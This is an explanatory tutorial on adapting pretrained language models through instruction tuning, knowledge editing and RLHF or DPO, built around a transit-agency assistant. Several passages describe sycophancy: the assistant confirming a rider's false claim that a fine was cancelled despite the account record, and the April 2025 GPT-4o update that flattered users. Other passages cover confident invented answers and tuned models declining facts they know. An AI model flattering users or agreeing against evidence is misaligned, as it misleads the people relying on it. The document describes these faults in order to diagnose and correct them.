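# Adapting a Pretrained Language Model: Instruction Tuning, Knowledge Editing, and Preference Alignment by RLHF or DPO

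## What a pretrained model lacks and three ways to change it

Adapting a pretrained language model means changing how it answers after its first, long round of training on text. The three main families of methods are instruction tuning, which trains the model to carry out requests; knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in its answers; and preference alignment, which makes it more likely to give the answers people would choose. Each corrects a different fault and needs a different kind of data. The faults result from what the first round of training optimises.

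### How a base model produces text

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is appended, the model assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

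The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. The chance that this model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt x and a response y made of n tokens,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A long response has a small probability even when each of its tokens is likely. For example, twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of about 0.12. Engineers therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here 20 × ln 0.9, about −2.1). Instruction tuning, knowledge editing and preference training all make some responses to a prompt more probable and others less.

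A neural network computes the probabilities, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical values set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a deep stack of alternating attention and feed-forward layers. In an attention layer, each position in the text takes in information from other positions, or only from earlier ones if the model writes from left to right. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bank", where a nearby "river" helps distinguish a riverbank from the kind of bank that handles payments. A feed-forward layer then processes each position on its own. The difference between the layers matters later because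 some editing methods rewrite particular layers.

Pretraining sets the weights. Developers feed the network running text, compare its predictions with the token that really came next, and adjust the weights to make that token more probable. The quantity they minimise, as Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, write it, is the negative log-likelihood of the text:

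loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A correct token with probability 0.44 adds 0.82 to this loss, but only 0.26 if training raises its probability to 0.77. The network produced by this training is called the base model.

That formula measures only how well the model predicts its training text. It doesn't account for the user, the present date or what people would like to read, and the gaps in a base model's behaviour follow from that. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures in which an early GPT model continued the prompt instead of answering it. A prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." A prompt to translate "The small dog" into French produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs are reasonable continuations, since plenty of documents contain lists of exercises or sentences about dogs.

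A base model can often answer a question if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. The training text includes many pages of frequently asked questions, so the prompt "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" makes "Charles" and then "Darwin" probable. But the model does not respond reliably across the different ways a user might phrase a request.

A pretrained model's knowledge also stops at a cutoff date. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which had a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024. OpenAI released it on August 7, 2025, so its newest training text was already more than ten months old.

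### A transit agency's assistant

Suppose a city transit agency wants an assistant to answer riders' questions. It chooses an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights so that others can run the model on their own machines and alter it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and offers access through an app or a programming interface. Few developers of open-weight models also publish the training text. Barolo names the OLMo 2 family, from the research institute AI2, as an example of models released with their training text.

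The agency should also check which version it is downloading. *Llama* and *OLMo* are names of model families, and one member of a family may be a base model while another has already been through several rounds of further training. Few developers publish a model at each stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) identifies OLMo as a notable exception, available at two sizes both as a base model and after successive steps of post-training (training that follows pretraining). The agency can compare these versions to help work out which step caused a problem.

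In trials, the agency finds three faults. A rider types "How do I get from Mill Road to the airport?" and the base model continues with "How long does the journey take? Can I bring a suitcase?", as if continuing a list of questions. The agency then moves to a version that answers questions, and a rider asks for the adult single fare. The model gives $2.50, but the fare rose to $3.00 after the training data's cutoff. Finally, a rider insists that the agency cancelled a fine. The model apologises and confirms the cancellation, even though the agency's software has placed the rider's account record in the prompt and the record lists the fine as unpaid. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of behaviour sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or flattery of them, even when they are wrong.

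Each fault calls for its own unit of data.

| Method | Unit of data | In the transit example | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | An instruction with a good response | "How do I get from Mill Road to the airport?" with "Take bus 14 to Central Station, then the airport train." | Carry out requests, including kinds of request absent from the data |
| Knowledge editing | A fact with its old and new value | Adult single fare: $2.50 becomes $3.00 | Change this fact and leave other answers as they were |
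| Preference alignment (RLHF or DPO) | A prompt with a preferred and a rejected response | The rider's claim and the account record; preferred: "Your account still shows the fine as unpaid."; rejected: "You're right, we cancelled it." | Make the preferred kind of response more likely than the rejected kind |

Instruction tuning trains the model on demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a response. The pairs cover tasks as varied as labelling the sentiment of a review and translating a Spanish sentence, and Jurafsky and Martin say a collection usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions. Variety matters more than the exact list of tasks, because the aim is for the model to follow instructions in general. The agency therefore does not need a pair for every journey in the city, but it cannot expect a pair about bus 14 to teach the model the rest of the timetable.

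An edit is much narrower. Shi and colleagues describe the goal as correcting a model's errors while preserving its performance on other inputs, using a moderate amount of computation. Both the correction and the preservation are difficult. If a rider asks whether $2.50 is enough for the bus, the edited model should answer no, even though nobody trained it on that question. Its answer about the child fare should not change.

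Preference data records which of two responses people like better, but the preferred response may still be bad. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a widely used dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response is a bare "Yes", and the chosen one wrongly states that all processed foods sold in bottles in the United States are called "smoothies". Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes an example of what to avoid. The agency's rejected response shows the model the false reassurance that riders should never get. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs to fit a separate scoring model and then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

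### Fine-tuning, adapters, retrieval and KL divergence

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters can change all of them. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) point out in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* that "fine-tuning" may mean updating every parameter, updating some layers while freezing the rest, or training small added parts. Two teams that both report fine-tuning a model may therefore have changed it in quite different ways.

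The most common of those added parts is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and learns a compressed correction to them. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 instead trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. Their product is a full-sized grid that the software adds to the frozen one. Because LoRA is a way of training and storing a change, it works equally well for instruction tuning and preference training. If the agency keeps the adapter separate, it can restore the original model by removing the adapter.

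Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a question arrives, the software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant text to the prompt. The agency's system might fetch the single page on adult fares from 200 pages of fares and rules. When the fare changes again, staff update that page. This makes retrieval the obvious alternative to knowledge editing for a fact like the fare, provided the search finds the right page and the model uses it.

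KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose the model's reply to the rider with the fine can begin only with "Yes" or "No", and that before training each has a probability of 0.5. After training, "No" has 0.8 and "Yes" 0.2. The divergence of the new model from the old is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

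An unchanged model would have a divergence of zero. The result depends on the order of comparison, and measuring the old model against the new gives about 0.22. In preference training, the old model is a frozen copy called the reference model, and a penalty on the divergence discourages the new model from moving too far from it. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes the usual version in RLHF, a penalty at every token that keeps the model near its instruction-tuned starting point.

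### Refinement, alignment and what other authors call them

We can sort the methods into two groups. Model refinement covers instruction tuning, which changes what tasks a model performs, and knowledge editing, which changes what facts it states. Model alignment covers RLHF and DPO, which change the answer a model gives when several are possible. The airport question and the fare belong under refinement, and the disputed fine belongs under alignment.

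Other papers define these terms differently. Shi and colleagues reserve "model refinement" for correcting errors by editing and treat instruction tuning as a separate category. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) does nearly the reverse, using "post-training refinement" for alignment training itself. "Adaptation" is a safer word for the whole field, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses "adaptation tuning" in this broad way.

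Authors classify instruction tuning less consistently than the other methods. Many count it as alignment. *Building Task Bots* names it and RLHF as the two main routes to an aligned model, and *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for "post-training alignment" that includes supervised fine-tuning, the usual technical name for instruction tuning. Afdideh and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning under both task specialization and alignment. This broad usage is reasonable because instruction data often contains refusals, such as a response declining to help obtain someone's social security number, so this stage already teaches the model something about which answers people want. The main reason to separate instruction tuning from alignment is that demonstrations and comparisons cost different amounts to collect and carry different information. *A Comprehensive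 Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) separates "instruction-tuning" from "alignment-tuning", and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise treats preference training as a distinct step after supervised fine-tuning, with its own goal.

The classification of knowledge editing also varies. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, group editing with retrieval, outside their sequence of training stages. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats it as an alignment problem, with the new fact as the preferred response and the old one as the rejected response. Under that approach, the agency's $3.00 and $2.50 form an ordinary preference pair. Refinement and alignment therefore differ in the purpose of the change, and the same training procedure can serve either purpose.

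"Alignment" also has a wider sense. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the goal of getting language models to avoid harm by acting in line with human needs and values. They add that the concept is badly underspecified, since it leaves open whose needs count and what happens when values conflict. RLHF and DPO are techniques for pursuing that goal, and a developer who calls a model "aligned" may mean only that it was trained with one of them.

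## Telling a stale fact from an unfollowed instruction or a bad preference

A wrong answer alone is not enough to identify its cause. When the transit assistant quotes the old $2.50 fare, its training text may have ended before the increase. The weights may also encode both fares but favour the old one, or the model may be repeating $2.50 because the rider mentioned it first. The agency can separate most of these cases with three inexpensive tests before it trains anything.

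### Three tests, in order

The first test is to reword the question, then to put a few solved examples before it (few-shot prompting). For the airport question, the prompt might contain four other journeys with their correct routes, followed by "Q: How do I get from Mill Road to the airport? A:". The examples show the form of an answer without changing the weights. If a model that ignored the plain request now gives a route, it already has the ability and only needs instruction tuning to make it respond to requests.

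The next test is to put the correct fact in the prompt and ask again. If the answer changes from $2.50 to $3.00, the model can use the new fare but its weights don't supply it, so retrieval or an edit is the likely remedy. If the answer stays wrong even with the fact in the prompt, adding more facts will probably not help.

Then run the original prompt many times with random sampling and count the good responses. If a good response has probability p on each run, the chance of missing it in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.05, that chance is 44% for sixteen runs and less than 1% for a hundred. A hundred failures in a row suggest that p is below about 3%. If good responses turn up in 30 of 100 runs, the model can already produce them, and preference training can make them more common. If none turn up, RLHF has almost no good responses to reward, and the agency should supply demonstrations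 or facts first.

Sampling can mislead when there are few possible answers. Fares come in round amounts, so a model that is guessing will sometimes answer $3.00. If it answers $3.25 just as often, it is guessing.

For the three transit faults, the results might look like this:

| Test | Airport question | Adult single fare | Disputed fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword and add solved examples | More questions when asked plainly; a route after four examples | $2.50 in every wording | Correct when asked neutrally; wrong when the rider insists |
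| Put the correct fact in the prompt | Still more questions, even with the timetable | $3.00 | No help: the record was already there |
| Sample 100 responses | A few routes among many lists of questions | $3.00 never appears | 30 say the fine is unpaid |
| Likely fault | Unfollowed instruction | Stale fact | Bad preference |

The neutral question identifies the problem in the case of the fine. If the model also misread the record when nobody was pressing it, the agency's problem would be reading, not flattery. The table also shows why better retrieval would not fix flattery. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to extend what models know, lists retrieval as suitable for facts but not for preferences.

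One fault can hide another. If the base model only produces questions when asked how to get to the airport, nobody can see whether it would name the wrong bus. So it makes sense to get the model answering first and check its facts afterwards.

### SLiCK: measuring how well a model knows a fact

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a procedure that turns repeated questioning and sampling into a score. It uses ten prompts for each question, and each prompt includes four randomly chosen questions of the same kind, with their answers. For "Where is Paris located?", the examples all ask where some other place is located.

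The model answers each prompt once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and 16 times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and zero means greedy decoding. Ten prompts per question therefore give 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers, and the share that match the correct answer determines the question's category.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example from the study |
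|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

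For PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, 24% of the study's facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. One correct answer in 160 samples, even by luck, is enough to move a fact out of Unknown. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts in their experiments on how training with unknown facts damages known ones.

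SLiCK alone can't distinguish a changed fact from one the model never learned, because it labels the current answer Unknown in both cases. The agency can get around this by running SLiCK twice, once with each fare as the correct answer. If $2.50 is HighlyKnown and $3.00 is Unknown, the fact is stale. If both are Unknown, the model is inventing a fare. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates stale recall from confabulation (made-up answers). It tested six small models on 3,511 samples each and found between 18 and 190 cases of stale recall per model. Llama 2, which had the earliest cutoff, had the most cases of both.

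The model's weights may also turn out to hold both fares to some degree. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies models whose weights hold the old and new versions of a fact but which tend to output the outdated one. An edit or further training then has to make the model output the new version instead, and can build on what the weights already hold.

Even an Unknown fact may be stored in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check recall, they asked four ordinary questions, two of them reversed so that the answer became the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall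 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Across the study, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly recall. The researchers chose facts that don't change, so the study didn't test stale ones. The results do suggest trying the question with reasoning on before editing the model.

### Knowledge cutoffs

The usual evidence for a stale fact is the model's knowledge cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists stated cutoffs from June 2024, for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, to June 2026, for Anthropic's current models, but found none for DeepSeek, Qwen or Moonshot. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives a cutoff of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra.

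A stated cutoff is the date of the newest text, and most of the training text is older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore define an effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia: the date of the version that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token,

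perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

so a lower value means that the model predicts the text better. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Yet the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. First, developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 release of the archive still contains many pages with years-old text. Second, the software developers use to remove duplicates misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The Pythia models support this explanation. Their training dataset included, by design, three copies of Wikipedia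 from March 2020, and their effective cutoff was also March 2020. A variant trained on deduplicated data had an earlier effective cutoff.

The same could happen with the fare. If forty pages in the training text list $2.50 and two list $3.00, the model will probably answer $2.50, even though the fare rose before the model's stated cutoff.

In newer models, recall can end before or after the official training cutoff. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models a date, asked repeatedly which way the market had moved, and recorded the last month before recall collapsed. Of the seven models with official cutoffs, recall ended three to eight months before the cutoff in five, at the cutoff in one, and a month after it in one. GPT-5.5's recall ended in June 2025, although its stated cutoff was December 2025.

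*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched their stated cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff at the end of April 2026, but its accuracy did not reach its low point until June. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge extended about four months past its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) offers a reason for such gaps, which is that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining text, while developers keep collecting data for later stages. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*.

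The two studies disagree partly because they mark different points. Li and colleagues date the month in which accuracy finishes falling. For Claude Haiku 5.5 that was June 2026, but the fall had begun in October 2025. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a stated cutoff of February 2025. Jia's estimate was four months earlier than that, while Li and colleagues' matched it. A model may also lack facts that predate its cutoff. Even in January 2025, just before its accuracy dropped, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 37.0% of the financial questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 25%.

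Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't work well. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models on 1,713 questions about news events. The larger gpt-oss model reported a cutoff of September 2021, while OpenAI stated mid-2024 and the model's answers to the news questions suggested September 2023. One fact also doesn't establish how recent the model's other facts are. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small OLMo models about 18 recurring facts in three phrasings each, and the answers did not consistently match a single year. The agency would learn more by testing the model on twenty dated changes to the agency's own fares and routes.

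### When the new fact is in the prompt

With web search, current models correctly answer most questions about changed facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' cutoffs, in areas such as finance, sport and drug regulation. With search on, the two gpt-oss models answered 92.4% and 95.4% of plain questions correctly. The harder cases are those in which the model did not use available evidence.

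Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, encountered an extreme version of this problem in November 2025, when he tried Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18 reported that the model kept replying that the year was 2024. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. He gave it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, but its replies described them as fabricated. The evidence in the prompt did not override what the model had learned in training.

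*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that models tend to favour memory over the prompt when they are larger or when the question is about a better-known subject. The wording of the question and unrelated prose around it also mattered. By that pattern, a small city's bus fare should be easier to override than a famous fact. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time, which are the facts people most want retrieval to update.

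The retrieved text may also contain the old fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two Qwen models answered questions with the latest statement in the prompt. Both became less accurate when the obsolete statement replaced an unrelated one, and every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the stale value. The test was small and synthetic, but the agency should still delete last year's fare page from its collection, or mark it as expired, when it adds the new one, because this takes little effort.

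Models can also rely too heavily on the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible but conflicting text. This complicates the test of adding the correct fact, because a model that changes its answer to $3.00 might have repeated any number in the prompt. Testing a false fare in a plainly unreliable passage can help check for this. If the model repeats that fare too, the agency has to screen the text its search retrieves.

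### A model that can give the good answer and gives another

The disputed fine is a case of sycophancy, which a paired test can measure. The model gets the same account record twice, once with a neutral question and once with the rider's false claim that the agency cancelled the fine. If 97 of 100 answers are correct with the neutral question but only 30 of 100 with the claim, the claim lowers accuracy by 67 percentage points. Missing knowledge can't explain the drop, because the record is the same both times. The agency should also test cases where the rider is right that the fine was cancelled, or it may train an assistant that contradicts everyone.

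In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it so flattering that users were soon sharing examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and returned users to an earlier version. In a follow-up post that May, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company wrote that its automated evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The older version behaved better without any new facts, which points to a bad preference.

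### Confident answers to questions the model cannot know

Some faults belong to two categories. A rider asks, "Is bus 14 running tonight?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, every 12 minutes." The model lacks this information because no training text could include tonight's service. It also shows a bad preference by guessing confidently instead of admitting the gap.

Models differ widely in this second respect, as Pęzik and colleagues' news questions show. Their prompt told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On events after its last measured cutoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller Google model, declined only 13%. Neither had much knowledge of those events, so most of the difference comes from how the models respond when they don't know an answer.

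The agency needs both retrieval and preference training. Retrieval can put tonight's service alerts in the prompt, but the assistant will still invent an answer whenever the search finds nothing. Preference pairs can cover those cases, with "I can't see tonight's service alerts" as the preferred response and the invented timetable as the rejected one. Without retrieval, an assistant trained on these pairs would stop inventing timetables but still couldn't tell riders whether the bus was running.

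A refusal also needs checking. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a tuned model may decline questions about events after its declared cutoff even though its pretraining text covered them. If the assistant declines to give the new fare, the agency can ask the base version the same question, with a few solved examples in the prompt. If the base version consistently answers $3.00 across several prompts, later training has taught the assistant not to give a fact it had already learned.

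## Instruction tuning: building the data and training on it

The agency's tests showed that the airport fault occurred because the model didn't follow an instruction. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on demonstrations until it usually responds with an answer. Most of the work is in building the data, since the training step is nearly the same as in pretraining.

### Collecting instructions and responses

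Instructions can come from real users, paid writers or other language models. The agency could start with its call-centre logs, which contain the phrasing riders use, including typos. Where the logs have few examples of a question, it could ask a model to rephrase it as a tourist or a night-shift worker might.

Each instruction then needs a response. Staff can write responses by hand, which is slow, or a stronger model can draft several and a check can select among them. Selection takes little work when a program can do the checking. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used another model to write up to 16 solutions per problem for the Python part of its data, and kept those that passed automatically generated tests. The agency could similarly check drafted routes against its timetable.

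The model will imitate the responses it is trained on, including their faults. Responses drafted by another company's model may mention that company or that model's cutoff date, so Ettinger and colleagues filtered these out. They also removed incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition and requests their model couldn't fulfill, such as those for images.

### The chat format

Software then joins each pair into one text, with special markers at the start of the user's turn and at the start and end of the assistant's turn. During tuning, the model learns to write an answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and to produce the end marker when the answer is complete. The software stops generating text when it reaches the end marker. Without it, a model might answer the airport question correctly and then write an invented question from the next rider.

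*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes this stage as teaching the model a chat protocol, including how to call tools and reply in the requested language and script. The agency must use the same chat markers in deployment as in training, because the model has not learned the cues in a different format.

### The loss on response tokens

Training then raises the probability of each response, given its instruction. For an instruction x and a response of n tokens, the loss is

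loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n

This is the pretraining loss, counted only on the response. The model still reads the instruction, but the instruction's tokens add nothing to the sum. If they did, training would also make the model better at writing riders' questions. The same masking applies to users' later turns and to text that tools return. For an educational question-answering system, *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026) counted the loss only on the assistant's reasoning and code.

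Suppose the right response is "Bus 14". The model gives "Bus" a probability of 0.5 and then "14" a probability of 0.2. Leaving aside the end marker, the loss is

−ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 ≈ 0.693 + 1.609 ≈ 2.303

or a mean of 1.151 per token. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, the sum falls to 0.734.

The loss also determines how strongly training pushes up the raw score of each correct token (the number the model converts into a probability). If the model gives the token probability p, the push is 1 − p, so it is strongest for the tokens the model least expects. It is 0.5 for "Bus" and 0.8 for "14". Some of the least expected tokens may state facts the model doesn't know, and training on those can make it less accurate on other facts.

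If the software averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, a 200-token response has a hundred times the weight of a two-token one. So a dataset with a few long essays and many short answers may train the model mostly on the essays.

The model continues from different text in training and in use. In training, it predicts "14" after the correct word "Bus", even if it would have started with a different word. In use, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike any of its demonstrations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with behaviour cloning in robotics and games, where a learner that copies an expert can compound its errors.

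### Epochs, learning rate and the held-out test

An epoch is one pass through the data, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Too many epochs or too high a rate can make the model memorise its training examples or lose earlier abilities. Ettinger and colleagues trained for two epochs to avoid overfitting and compared several learning rates. For their 7-billion-parameter chat model they chose 8 × 10⁻⁵, just over a quarter of the peak rate used in its pretraining (3 × 10⁻⁴).

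Before training, the agency should set aside a few hundred instructions for testing. It should hold out whole groups of related questions, because twenty rewordings of the Mill Road question split between the training and test sets would make the test too easy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports discarding a training run because of a data-splitting error and rebuilding that part of the curriculum.

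Loss on held-out examples can be a poor measure of answer quality, so the usual rule of stopping when it starts to rise can end training too soon. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, the held-out loss began to rise after one epoch, but people's ratings of the answers improved with further training, and OpenAI trained it for 16 epochs. A better method is to save the model at several points, have each version answer the held-out questions, and score the answers. Ettinger and colleagues chose among saved versions using a suite of benchmarks, then tried questions by hand to catch problems the benchmarks missed.

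### FLAN, InstructGPT and LIMA

Early instruction tuning reused datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google rewrote more than 60 language datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them to produce FLAN. To test the model on one type of task, they trained it without any datasets of that type. It did better on most of these unseen types than it had before tuning, evidence that it had learned to follow instructions in general.

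FLAN's instructions were still mostly exam-like tasks. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) presented InstructGPT, which was trained on instructions closer to ordinary use. Its supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and many from contractors, who also wrote the responses. The model was then trained on human preferences.

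*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta, 2023) used far less data, tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples with no preference training. People judged the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

Developers have not generally followed LIMA in using small datasets. The supervised data for OLMo 2 had 939,344 prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), and OLMo 3 uses more than two million. Even the 0.3-billion-parameter model in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) was fine-tuned on about 3.16 million examples.

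### The OLMo 3 recipe

Ettinger and colleagues published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. The team then made two main versions of each size: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning.

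| Stage | Think | Instruct | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.27 million prompts (7B) | 2.15 million prompts | Responses to imitate |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs (7B), 200,000 (32B) | 260,000 pairs | A better and a worse response |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | about 172,000 prompts | A program or a judge model scores each answer |

Think and Instruct use similar numbers of supervised prompts, but the 7B Think model trains on 45.4 billion tokens and the 7B Instruct model on 3.4 billion, because Think's responses include long reasoning. The Instruct data includes about 302,000 prompts from real chatbot users, about 228,000 examples of tool use, and about 90,000 prompts from FLAN.

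To choose the mixture, the team started with 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 of one kind at a time. On OLMo 2, examples with precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 61.7 to 74.1, but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Math data doubled the score on the MATH benchmark but lowered the IFEval score to 54.0. The agency could run a smaller version of this experiment, adding its fare questions and its complaints separately to see what each improves and harms.

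The team also removed training text that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks. It flagged a test question if at least half of the question's eight-word sequences also appeared in a training example.

After the supervised stage alone, the 7B Think model scored 94.4 on MATH, compared with 40.0 for the base model. Part of that difference comes from the test conditions. The base model's prompt included four solved problems and its output was limited to 1,024 tokens, while the tuned model had no solved examples and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Learning to use the longer limit is a benefit of tuning, but the 54-point difference overstates how much mathematics the model learned.

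Training on more demonstrations can lower a model's scores. When the team continued supervised training of a 7B Think model on responses from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect these responses were weaker than those the model had already seen. When they instead used DPO, pairing the same responses with worse ones from a much smaller model, the average rose to 72.9.

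Newer open releases use similar training stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also releases checkpoints taken after supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents an eight-stage recipe that uses public supervised data and no newly commissioned human annotation.

### IFEval and IFBench

A program can check whether a model followed certain kinds of instructions. IFEval tests about 25 of these, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. IFBench tests 58 newer ones, chosen to show whether a model can follow constraints it hasn't practised. OLMo 3 used IFEval during development and kept IFBench as an unseen test.

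| Test and model | After supervised stage | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| IFEval, Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench, Instruct 7B | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| IFBench, Instruct 32B | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

After the supervised stage, Instruct is close to its final IFEval score but still has much to gain on IFBench. Longer reinforcement learning made the biggest difference for the 32B Think model, whose IFBench score rose from 34.4 after DPO to 68.1. That training used constraint types from IFEval and from a separate IFBench training set, so IFBench is the better measure of performance on unfamiliar constraints. Small differences in IFEval scores mean little because the scores vary by about 0.9 points from run to run.

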